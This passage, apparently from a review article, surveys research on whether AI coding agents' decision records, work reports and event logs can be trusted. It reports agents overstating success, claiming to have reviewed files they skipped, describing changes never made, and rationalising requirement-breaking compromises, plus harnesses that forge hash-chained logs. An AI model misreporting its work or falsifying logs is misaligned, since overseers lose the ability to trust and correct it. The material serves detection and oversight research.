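The proof assumes that the company never invents entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both omissions and inventions, in an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite. They modified the harness of aider, a coding agent, to write a false event log. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, calls its tools and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness also protected the log with a hash chain. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because the harness had calculated the hashes from entries that were already false.

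A second log exposed all 28. A separate process kept this log, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, in a place the harness could not write to. The ledger recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then checked each log against the other. Entries missing from the harness's log were omissions, and entries found only in that log were inventions or rewrites.

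This was the easiest of Dai and colleagues' tests, because they knew which errors they had planted. For a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules first and then collected 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. They made altered copies of 66 of the logs, and the program found 64 of the alterations. Its check for invented entries flagged none of the 84 originals. In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it allowed only the exceptions named in advance. That number fell to one after they added more exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading those logs.

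In another test, a model was given the comparison rules and asked to insert fabrications that would escape detection. The original check caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because it tested only whether the model had ever written that sentence. A stricter check, which let each genuine sentence count only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

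The ledger also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs from the GPT-5.5 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those logs contained nothing false, but a reader could not tell from them that calls were missing.

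Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues gave language models one log at a time, the model with the fewest false alarms recognised 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, recognised 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Yet most teams can rely only on careful reading. A language model audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

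The experiments used five harnesses and tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to long sessions. The ledger's copy of the messages can also contain false information. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test result into a passing one before it reached the model, and the ledger's copy contained the false result too. The ledger had separately captured the test's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

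A stated reason can't be checked by running it, as a test can. If the model writes that it chose Redis because of the 500 jobs per second, a ledger can show that the model wrote that sentence and when, but not that the sentence is true.

### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, distinguishes four properties of a decision record that are easy to confuse. The table applies them to ADR 7.

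| Property | What it requires | ADR 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record has the right form, as far as a program can check without understanding the decision. | Passes. It has a number, a date, a recognised status and text under every heading. |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. | Partly. The options and drawbacks are clear, but there is no source for the 500 figure, no name of a decision-maker and no condition for reconsidering. |
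| Fidelity | What the record says about the decision is true. | Unknown. The agent may have compared both options on 2 March, or installed Redis by default and written the comparison afterwards. |
| Merits | The decision was right. | Unknown. PostgreSQL might have handled the load with one server fewer. |

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is both adequate and true. Even when the decision it describes is bad, a sufficient record is useful because a reviewer can find the mistake in it. In one invented example, a truthful record describes a decision in which a computer system misapplied its own rule about changes to clinical trials. The record passes every automatic check, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed dates gets a different answer from the system's.

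The scheme is meant for institutional decisions, such as whether to accept a disputed label in a dataset or release an image for a campaign. Brandes considers ADRs the closest format to it that practitioners use, but finds that they have no place for the authority behind a decision, its scope, what it does not establish or how to challenge it. This criticism is a little harsh on MADR, which has room for the names of those who decided. A formal way to challenge decisions also matters less to a team that can reopen its own.

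Fidelity is the property that no check of the record alone can establish. A program given only the text of ADR 7 returns the same result whether the agent compared the options before choosing or invented the comparison afterwards, because the text is the same in both cases. This argument has the same form as the proof about the unlogged email, which Brandes cites, and it applies equally to a language model or a person who reads only the record. Such a reader may notice a contradiction and conclude that something in the record is false, but a consistent record can be false too.

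The dates in a record do not prove when the decision was made or when the record was written. One of the checks in *Record Sufficiency* flags a record whose creation time is more than 24 hours after the decision, but it takes both times from the record itself, and the writer could have made up either one.

To demonstrate the limit, Brandes took an invented record of a dispute over a dataset label. A model and one of three annotators had disagreed with the result, but Brandes rewrote the record to make the decision look unanimous. The false version passed all the automatic checks. Exposing it would require comparing it with something outside the record, such as the annotation platform's log.

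An independently written event log could show whether ADR 7 records the dates and order of events accurately, but not whether it gives the real reason for the choice. Finding out how often the checkable statements in agents' records are wrong would require separate empirical work.

### What automatic checks can catch

Brandes also measured what automatic conformance checks detect. The four checks test whether the required sections exist, whether the record has the extra fields its subject area needs, whether the main answers contain any text, and whether the parts agree with each other. A program generated 164 copies from three invented records, putting one defect in each copy.

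| Defect | Copies | Rejected by the check for required sections | Rejected by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| A main answer is empty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field for the subject area is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts contradict each other | 30 | 0 | 30 |

These figures don't measure error rates for real records, because Brandes wrote the records, the checks and the defects. Brandes also designed the last three kinds of defect so that the first check would accept them, and acknowledges in the paper that the pattern in the table follows from that design.

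The individual cases are more informative, because one example is enough to show that a check can fail. A record in which all 19 main answers were blank still passed the check for required sections. The example records supplied with the format passed all four checks, although they came from a template and gave the same route for challenging a disputed label as for challenging the admission of a piece of software. Brandes also looked at 25 real statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content. In one, the compulsory field for the facts of the case contained the word "VIDE", French for "empty".

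A pre-commit hook can reject any ADR that lacks a Consequences section. This will catch an agent that forgets the section, but any text under the heading will pass.

### Links to events instead of stated reasons

A link is stronger evidence when a program creates it automatically from something that happened. Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, built a coding agent that connects pieces of code to the failed tests that led to their revision. It works in a loop:

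1. A model writes a program from a description of the task.
2. A model writes tests, each with an input and the expected output.
3. The system runs the tests. If one fails, it sends the failure and the current code to a model, which returns an explanation and a revised program.
4. The system compares the old and new versions. For each piece of code that changed, it stores the name of the failed test, the round number and the text of the failure.

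The text of the failure goes from the testing tool to the database without passing through the model. The model's explanation goes into a separate table. A reader can therefore look up which test failed before a line changed without relying on the model's explanation.

Alssadi and colleagues tried this on 30 small programming tasks, such as converting Roman numerals, with Grok-3-beta writing the code and DeepSeek-V3 writing the tests. On average, 30% of the pieces of code were linked to a failed test. This figure is hard to interpret because the results also list such links for seven tasks that supposedly needed no repair. In an earlier set of 20 tasks, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing both the code and the tests, the average was 21%.

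The rest of the code has no link because the model wrote it at the start and never revised it. This is a serious gap for architectural decisions, because an agent makes many of them in its first draft. If the agent had used Redis from the beginning and every test had passed, TraceCoder would report nothing about Redis.

Even where a link exists, the test may be wrong. Alssadi and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote tests with an incorrect expected output. A change made to satisfy such a test would be accurately linked to a mistaken requirement. Code may also change in a repair round for an incidental reason, such as formatting, and receive the same link as the actual fix.

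A failed test also explains why the agent changed something, but not why it made that particular change. In one illustrative case, a calculator program failed a test of whether it multiplied before adding. The model then made a much larger change, replacing a built-in Python function with its own parser, and cited a security policy against the function. According to Alssadi and colleagues, the model had introduced that policy itself. The stated reason therefore needs evidence beyond the recorded test failure.

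In the email service, the equivalent event would be the PostgreSQL queue failing a load test at 500 jobs per second just before the agent replaced it with Redis. That failure would be much better evidence for the reason given in ADR 7 than the word "because" is, but it would not show why the agent switched to Redis instead of tuning PostgreSQL until the test passed.

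## Are the factual statements in agents' records accurate?

ADR 7 contains about ten factual statements that a reader can check without knowing why the agent chose Redis. Some are about the project, such as that the service already uses PostgreSQL and that the system must handle 500 jobs per second, and others are about the technology, such as that a crash can lose jobs Redis has not yet saved to disk. These statements can be false even if the record truthfully describes how the agent decided. For example, an agent could misread the requirements, choose Redis because of the incorrect 500 figure, and accurately record that as its reason.

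Evidence from ADRs is scarce. Most of what researchers know about agents' factual errors comes from pull-request descriptions, reports and answers to developers, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md. Each result applies to ADRs to the extent that they contain the same kinds of statement as the text studied.

### What the agent changed and checked

A pull-request description resembles the part of an ADR that tells the reader what the agent built. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a strong mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%. A program gave each pull request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

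score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope measure is high if the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The file-type measure is high if the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, are among those that changed. The task-type measure is high if the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a strong mismatch.

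The program can calculate all three without interpreting the description. If an agent wrote that its new queue handles 500 jobs per second, the score would be the same whether or not that was true.

To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. The score flagged 54.8% of the descriptions they judged misaligned (a recall of 0.548). Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were acceptable. Correcting the count for both kinds of error gives 406 × 0.742 ÷ 0.548, or about 550 pull requests (2.4%). This estimate is rough because Gong and colleagues chose the 600 to cover the range of scores rather than purely at random. The count also excludes descriptions that were only partly wrong.

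Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. In the most common type, at 45.4%, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. The equivalent in the email service would be an ADR that describes a Redis queue when the code has none. A reader could discover this error with a quick search of the code.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a strong mismatch between description and code, and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the false descriptions, but another likely explanation is that some of the work was unfinished, and a maintainer would reject unfinished work whatever its description. GitHub Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work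 on it", so some of these pull requests were probably unfinished. For Cursor, the acceptance rates were 67.7% with a strong mismatch and 73.3% without, too close to establish a difference. The overall association still remained after the researchers allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

Researchers find many more errors when they check individual claims against session logs. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents gave real users about their work. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the evidence in the log. This rate is higher than 1.7% partly because one bad claim is enough for a report to be counted, and partly because the reports cover tests and results as well as code changes.

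In one example, a user reported that database tables were missing, and the agent added calls to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". That claim would probably have passed a comparison with the code, because the calls were there. However, the routine they used discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the user saw the same errors again. Overstated success of this kind made up 69.3% of a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected.

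The Consequences section of an ADR is prone to the same mistake. ADR 7 states that email jobs do not compete with customer queries for the database, which sounds like an observation but may be an untested prediction. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that reads a report alongside the session log. It scored 93.06% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. A team could try this on ADRs only if it had kept the session logs.

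An ADR may also describe how thorough the agent was, for instance by stating that it reviewed every service that sends email. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running twelve different models to review sets of files. A file counted as viewed if the agent saw just one distinctive line of it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything. The rate could differ for an agent choosing a queue, which may have fewer files to read. The code can't show which files an agent opened, so a reader would again need the event log to check the claim.

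### Facts, explanations and predictions

In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) measured how accuracy varies with the kind of statement. Leith studied the development of a 21,000-line program that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software. Claude wrote all the code and tests, following 678 instructions from a user. Leith published the session transcripts, which most collections of AI-written code lack. The collection that Gong and colleagues used, for example, has none and ends in August 2025, before recent improvements in AI coding.

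Leith checked Claude's answers to the user in four steps:

1. A model split the answers into 9,967 statements. Leith kept the 6,818 that a reader would be most likely to notice, such as those in concluding paragraphs and summary tables.
2. A model sorted the statements by kind.
3. For about 3,900 of them, a script collected evidence by running the code, searching it and tracing its history. A model could look for more evidence if it needed to.
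4. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each judged whether the statements were accurate. A person then checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of statement.

Facts and explanations were judged against the code as it was when Claude answered, and diagnoses and proposals against what happened next, such as whether a repair aimed at the supposed cause fixed the problem. The table shows the results based on Claude's verdicts, which were close to Codex's. The examples are invented.

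| Kind of statement | Example from the email service | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The service stores its data in PostgreSQL. | 94.3% |
| Explanation of existing code | A failed job returns to the queue after a minute. | 91.1% |
| Diagnosis of a problem | Emails are late because workers wait for the database. | 89.3% |
| Proposed fix | Moving the jobs to Redis will remove the delay. | 79.4% |

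The last figure understates the accuracy of proposals because it counts a proposal as inaccurate if the user decided against it for any reason. Without those cases, accuracy was 93.4%.

A document with many statements can be likely to contain an error even if each statement is rarely wrong. In Leith's study, 23.0% of answers contained at least one inaccurate statement, excluding proposals. If each of the ten statements in ADR 7 had a 94.3% chance of being true, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or about 44%. Errors probably cluster in some records, which would lower this figure, but a reader who needs a particular fact should still check it.

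Some errors were hard to spot from the text alone. Claude told the user that four functions ran "millions of times", 33 seconds after counting at most 296,681 calls to any of them. The correct number was in the session transcript, but the answer sounded plausible to a reader who hadn't checked it.

Leith also searched the transcripts for coding errors that Claude had corrected before committing. In 15 of 105 cases where Claude wrote code and tested it (14.3%), a test failed because of a real error and Claude fixed it. Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and three were failures to update tests or scripts after a correct change. None of these errors appeared in the commits, so the Git history could not be used to check a statement in an ADR that the first approach had worked. Leith could not examine every session, because the coding tool deletes transcripts after 30 days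 by default.

This is one unusual project, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Answers in a conversation also differ from ADRs because an agent usually gives them during the work. The ordinary facts in an ADR are probably the most comparable to those answers, because an agent can look them up the same way in both cases.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, studied more projects but a different kind of text, the visible reasoning of four open-weight models. They ran the models on the same 100 programming tasks and extracted 76,537 claims about the requirements, the existing code and possible fixes. A separate agent checked the claims against the original code and library documentation, and refuted 11.2% of them. A manual check of a sample of these refutations confirmed 86.3%, which implies that at least 9.6% of all claims were false.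 The true rate may be higher, because nobody looked for false claims among those the agent had accepted.

The checking agent refuted 5.5% of claims about requirements, 13.5% of claims about existing code and 14.7% of claims about what a fix would achieve. These tasks came with detailed instructions, so agents may misstate requirements more often when a user gives them only a sentence or two.

Only 11.3% of the confirmed errors referred to something nonexistent or to the wrong thing. More often, the agent named a real function or setting and misdescribed it. In one run, an agent added a method to validate Redis settings and reasoned that the program would call it when loading its configuration. The program validated only the top-level sections of the configuration, so it never called the method and accepted invalid settings. Searching the code for the names in a record would not expose an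 error like this, so the reader would have to follow what the program does.

Finished ADRs could have a lower error rate than visible reasoning, because agents correct some of their mistakes as they work. The mistakes that remain can do harm. Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect solutions to at least one false claim, and when they corrected such a claim, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. But 96.7% of the successful runs also contained false claims. A false statement in an ADR is only weak evidence that the design is bad, but it is a reason to check whatever depends on it.

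### Details from other projects

da Silva and Gama (2026), in *GADR*, examined the text of ADRs directly. Their system writes ADRs from transcripts of design meetings. It extracts possible decisions, reviews and revises the list, then retrieves related ADRs and web pages to add detail. They tried it on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers.

The retrieved material made the ADRs fuller but also introduced details that nobody had mentioned in the meeting. One ADR for an online shooting game stated that the network should support "500 concurrent connections and 5000+ Daily Active Users". Da Silva and Gama traced these numbers to an ADR from an unrelated project. Another unsupported claim was "93% industry adoption". The 500 jobs per second in ADR 7 could have a similar origin.

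The system also recorded some tentative ideas as accepted decisions. One participant pointed out that the team had discussed a Python script only as a possibility. Such errors are particularly serious in an ADR because later agents may treat anything marked "accepted" as binding.

Project participants nevertheless rated the ADRs highly, finding them clear and complete in 51 of 55 assessments. Four senior architects listed 23 decisions from the transcripts, and the ADRs covered about 18 of them. Neither result measures factual accuracy. Da Silva and Gama give examples of unsupported statements but did not count them, so their study shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

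Longer records also give a reader more to check. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) compared models' accounts of design decisions with the projects' own documented versions. About two thirds of the models' accounts were 2 to 10 times as long as the projects' versions. For the database Cassandra, a model turned a one-line decision about intercepting messages between servers into a list of six items.

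### Records that do not match the current code

Some records are accurate about the locations of files and folders but much less accurate about the rules the code follows. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. The files mentioned 41,090 paths to folders or other files, and a program could not find 5.3% of them. A manual check of a sample showed that many of the missing paths were examples or other text that did not describe the project, which lowered the estimated error rate to 2.2%. The rate for README files, which developers write mainly for people, was similar at 3.5%.

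Ghimire and Damian also tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One rule barred agents from using a library of interface components because the team was removing it, but the code still used it in 132 places.

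Such a rule may be a sensible instruction for new code, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a description of the existing code. An ADR has the same ambiguity. "We will use a Redis queue" can be an accurate statement of a decision before anyone has built the queue, and a reader cannot tell from the status "accepted" whether the work is finished. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams record the current exceptions and the direction of change along with the target.

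These results apply better to records written for agents than to records written by agents, because only a quarter of the files were added in commits with a visible trace of an agent.

Other statements are true at first and become false when the code changes. Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 correct paths for a median of 1.7 months, and 2.6% became outdated in that time. Developers or agents had fixed 61% of these by the end, usually in the same commit that changed the code. The other 39% had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

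*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), by Treude and Baltes, reports that an automatic checker found at least one outdated reference to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Some of these references may be false alarms, since fewer than half of the missing paths that Ghimire and Damian reviewed were real errors.

Unlike an instruction file, an ADR has a date. If the email service moves off PostgreSQL next year, ADR 7 will still correctly describe the situation on 2 March 2026, but a reader may take it as current. An outdated sentence about the database may not cause a noticeable error the way a wrong path usually does.

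Agents that do notice an error may leave it in place. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and had agents fix bugs with each instruction left alone, corrected or removed. One instruction told agents to run tests in a folder that had moved. Agents ran the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the system reported success because of how agents shortened the output. Agents generally found the right folder within a few steps and fixed the bug. In 732 runs across all three projects, no agent repaired the instruction file. The next agent would therefore meet the same error, and the team would have little reason to look for it because the bug was fixed.

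*Codified Context* (2026) describes a more harmful case, in which an outdated specification led an agent to connect a game's damage calculations to obsolete code. The result looked correct until testing. The project has since added a script that warns an agent at the start of a session if recent commits changed code but not its specification. A team could do the same for ADRs by listing the files each one concerns. The warning would identify records to check, though many code changes do not make a record false.

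### Automatic checks for violated decisions

Teams can also check whether the code follows an ADR. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* tested this on 980 ADRs from 109 repositories. For each decision, a program retrieved the five most relevant pieces of code. A model then judged whether the code complied with the decision, violated it or didn't contain enough information to tell, and three other models reviewed that judgement.

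In a sample of 305 human-checked decisions, the best model was right 91.1% of the time. It recognised 87.6% of the violations and 68.8% of the cases that the code could not settle. In the other unsettled cases, it gave a definite answer without enough evidence. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment made up 42% of the cases that models misjudged. For ADR 7, the code might show that the service connects to Redis, but not whether the team monitors the Redis server.

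The definition of a violation also included decisions for which the retrieved code showed no sign of compliance, so a search that missed the right file could make a sound implementation look like a violation. The models were small by current standards, with 7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters. Newer models would probably make fewer interpretation mistakes, but they would still need access to information outside the source code, such as deployment settings.

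An opinion piece from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that a model may help find the relevant ADR, but that an explicit rule should decide whether the code violates it. Anyone could then repeat the check and see which ADR and which line of code led to the result.

In rough outline, Ghimire and Damian had a model translate each written rule into a precise form, a person review it, and an ordinary program apply it to the code. The program flagged 51 rules as already broken when written, but closer review confirmed only 33. In 15 of the other cases, the precise form did not match the original sentence or left out an exception. The program also missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 that it had passed. A repeatable check can thus be wrong every time if it is based on a misreading of the ADR.

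False alarms are a practical problem because new violations are rare. The program flagged 30 of the 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule, and human review confirmed 14 of the 30 as violations. Automatically blocking every flagged commit would have blocked 16 acceptable commits along with the 14 violations.

These checks also test only the decision in a record. ADR 7 would pass as long as the service used Redis, even if the 500 figure came from another project. If ADR 7 failed, the team would have to work out whether an agent had ignored the decision or the team had changed its mind without writing a new ADR.

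## What do agents leave out of their records?

Suppose the agent that built the email service also decided to try each failed message three times and then delete it. If no ADR mentions this, a reader can check every statement in ADR 7 and still not learn that the service deletes customers' email. A reader can find an error by comparing a statement with the code or the log, but to find an omission they first have to know what the record should have contained.

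Researchers also have difficulty detecting what agents leave out. Yang and colleagues built their catalogue of false claims from statements that users had challenged, so it can't include choices that an agent never mentioned. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Counting omissions requires a fuller list to compare against the record. Da Silva and Gama could tell that their ADRs missed about five decisions only because senior architects had separately listed the decisions in each meeting.

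### How much agents' reports omit

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used event logs as the fuller list. They compared an agent's final message to the user with its log of tool calls in 5,115 real coding sessions, and defined omission as:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions, an omission rate of 0.906. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Most of this omission is harmless, since a complete report would be as long as the log. The omission rate was also a poor warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

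Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of steps in the agent's plan, log and report in 2,327 sessions. The report resembled the log when the agent had followed its plan, but the further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan. An agent that planned to compare Redis with PostgreSQL but skipped the comparison might therefore write an ADR that reads as if the comparison took place. The measure is coarse because it sorts all steps into six types and most reports contain few claims. It shows a tendency, but does not show that any particular report is false.

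Supervisors also need to know more than which actions an agent took. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, had a model extract facts about failures, risks, decisions and progress from sessions on 37 programming tasks and turn them into 4,799 questions. A model scored 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports, and 92.7% when it had the full session record. The agent itself scored 93.6% when asked in a copy of its session. The agents could therefore supply most of the information missing from their reports, but only to someone who knew what to ask.

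In one case, an agent working on Django, a Python web framework, found that a password change could cause a server error for users logged in on a second device, but left this out of its reports. More often, a report mentioned an issue but gave too little detail to answer the question about it. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to this lack of detail. Adding a bare mention to such reports did not raise the score, while adding evidence from the session raised it by 19 percentage points more than the mention did. By analogy, a reader learns little from "we considered PostgreSQL" unless the ADR also records what the agent tried and found.

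Models wrote, answered and graded most of these questions, and some questions were about details that few supervisors would want, such as test script names. The gap was still 36 points among questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision.

### Choices the agent never treated as choices

An agent may leave out a choice because it never compared any options, for example when it copies the style of nearby code. Zhu and colleagues found that the location of existing code affects whether agents copy it. When three files for the feature under development used an alternative style, agents adopted it in 96% of runs, compared with 4% when the three files belonged to a neighbouring feature. In some settings, moving one example to a different file changed the rate from 0% to 100%. The researchers scored only the code, so their results don't show whether the agents noticed an alternative.

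Another model can look for such choices afterwards. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as something the code relies on that the prompt does not state and that could have been different without violating the prompt. One of its examples is a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. The resulting code made at least five assumptions in fewer than a dozen lines. Two were to hash passwords with MD5, which is no longer safe for this purpose, and to keep sessions only in memory, so a restart would log everyone out.

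AssumptionMiner gives a model the prompt and the finished code and asks it to list every design decision that the prompt did not require, with at least one realistic alternative for each. A program then links each of these assumptions to the lines of code it affects. A developer can confirm an assumption or change it. If the developer changes it, for example from MD5 to the safer bcrypt, the system rewrites only the linked lines. The rewritten code was valid Python in 83.3% of cases, while every method that worked on the whole program always produced valid code.

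Each assumption also has a field for why the model made the choice. The extraction prompt contains only the request and the code, so any rationale in this field is reconstructed after the fact.

Wu tested the extraction on 180 short Python tasks with 676 reference assumptions. Wu scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reference assumptions found with the share of extracted assumptions that were correct. The best combination of open-weight models scored 0.816 when an assumption only had to belong to the right category, such as error handling. The score fell to 0.66 when the assumption also had to describe the same decision as the reference, which is the relevant test for a reader who wants to know what the agent decided.

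AssumptionMiner's results were worse for storage and security, although only 13 of the 676 assumptions were in these categories. One assumption it missed was that a program kept its users in memory. The only sign of this was a line creating an empty dictionary. The choice between Redis and PostgreSQL is also a storage decision, so AssumptionMiner is least proven on the kind of choice that most often deserves an ADR.

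GPT-4o wrote the reference list. Two developers reviewed 111 of its entries and judged 110 to be valid assumptions, but they assessed only listed entries, so their review could not reveal assumptions that GPT-4o had missed. Omitting those assumptions would not lower any model's score.

### Compromises the agent accepted

Sometimes an agent does notice that a choice conflicts with a requirement, and then persuades itself that the conflict is acceptable. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing. The term applies when three conditions hold:

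1. The agent considers a design that meets the requirement.
2. It commits to another design that, going by the task description, does not.
3. It accepts the second design for a reason that does not follow from the task description.

The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to let a conversion partly succeed. If field *a* converts and fields *b* and *c* fail, the program should keep *a* and record the two failures. A method called refine then accepts new data, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". Structured fields are those already converted, so *a* must keep its value even if the new data contains a different one.

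The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. This met the requirement, but the agent saw that if the new data fixed *b* and contained nothing for *c*, the original error message for *c* would disappear. The task did not require keeping that message, but the agent wanted to. It therefore decided to merge the new data into the whole original input, which allowed the new data to overwrite *a*. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" and reinterpreted "preserving" to fit this decision. The code failed two of 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

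The compromise was also unnecessary. When Wang and Zhang had the agent reconsider, it wrote a version that left *a* alone and kept the error for *c*, and all 69 tests passed. In an ADR for the first version, the agent could have accurately written that it merged the inputs to keep error messages, but a reader could not have learned from that explanation that the design broke a requirement.

Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. Suppose the email service is required never to lose an accepted message. ADR 7 records that a crash can lose jobs, but not that this would break the requirement. For each type, the table shows how an agent might have justified this and how many reported choices Wang and Zhang found with two models.

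| Type of reason | Possible reasoning in the email service | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | A message counts as accepted only once Redis has saved it to disk. | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Redis will not crash between saves. | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | Losing a second's worth of email is good enough. | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | Saving every job at once would be too slow for 500 jobs per second. | 13 | 23 |
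| Total | | 90 | 227 |

The 90 items came from 61 of the 113 tasks, and the 227 came from 105. The counts cover only what agents reported, so DeepSeek may have compromised more often or may only have reported a larger share of its compromises. They also include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two language models labelled the items, and one of the researchers checked only the ones the models disagreed on.

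### How the request affects what agents report

Wang and Zhang obtained these reports with a method they call SATISFIX. Just before the agent writes code, it receives a message presented as coming from the maintainers of the task description. The supposed maintainers say they may revise the description and ask where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. For each case, the agent gives the requirement, its choice and its reason. It learns from the next message that the maintainers did not send the first and that the task has not changed. The agent is also asked to list the alternatives to every reported choice and plan how to check the choice against the description. It then carries out the plan and finishes the task.

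The idea is that an agent which has accepted a compromise sees no mistake to report, but can still describe the compromise as advice on how to improve the requirements. Wang and Zhang tested this by changing the request to GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Request before coding | Tasks passed, of 113 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 43.4% |
| Review the plan for mistakes | 50 | 44.2% |
| Report departures from the requirements when asked directly, then reconsider them | 49 | 43.4% |
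| Report them as advice to the maintainers, without reconsidering | 54 | 47.8% |
| Report them as advice to the maintainers, then reconsider | 56 | 49.6% |

Asking directly did no better than not asking. This suggests that "explain your decision" may be a poor request for ADRs, since it asks an agent to justify a decision it already considers justified. "Which requirements would have to change for this design to be fully correct?" might bring out more. A team could ask this truthfully, without inventing maintainers, because real teams revise their requirements.

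The evidence for this is indirect, however. Wang and Zhang compared how many tasks passed under each request, not how many compromises the agent reported. An agent might have reported the same choices when asked directly and then failed to correct them. Each row also comes from a single run, and the best and worst differ by seven tasks. Over four runs each, SATISFIX averaged 50.2% and the unmodified agent 44.3%, with standard deviations of nearly three points. The benefit of the whole method is therefore better established than the effect of the wording.

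The question in SATISFIX also comes only once, before the code exists, so it would miss a compromise the agent makes while debugging. A team using a similar question for ADRs would need to repeat it at the end.

### Alternatives listed but never examined

The simplest case is the pseudo-alternative, an option nobody would have picked. In *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)*, Zimmermann (2023) gives an example that compares PostgreSQL only with writing a new database system from scratch. He calls the habit of considering only one option a "Sprint" and recommends searching for real alternatives and reporting the results.

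A coding agent's record can list a realistic alternative that the agent never examined. A model can produce two plausible drawbacks of PostgreSQL from general knowledge in a few seconds, whether or not it considered using it. The senior architects who reviewed da Silva and Gama's ADRs found a related error in one record, which presented Lambda, Amazon's service for running code without managing servers, as a rejected alternative, although the team had discussed it only tentatively.

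Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, describe how an agent can settle on one interpretation early and follow it for the rest of a run. They look for this by running the same task several times and comparing the model's internal activity at a given step. High similarity suggests that the model has settled, but a confidently wrong agent can be as consistent across runs as a correct one. If the agent in the email service settled on Redis at the start, the comparison in ADR 7 might describe an option the agent never really considered.

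An event log can show whether the agent tested PostgreSQL, but not whether the agent considered it in unlogged reasoning. An ADR would be more informative if it recorded for each alternative whether the agent ran it, read its documentation or relied on general knowledge. A reader could check the first two against the log.

### Training models to confess

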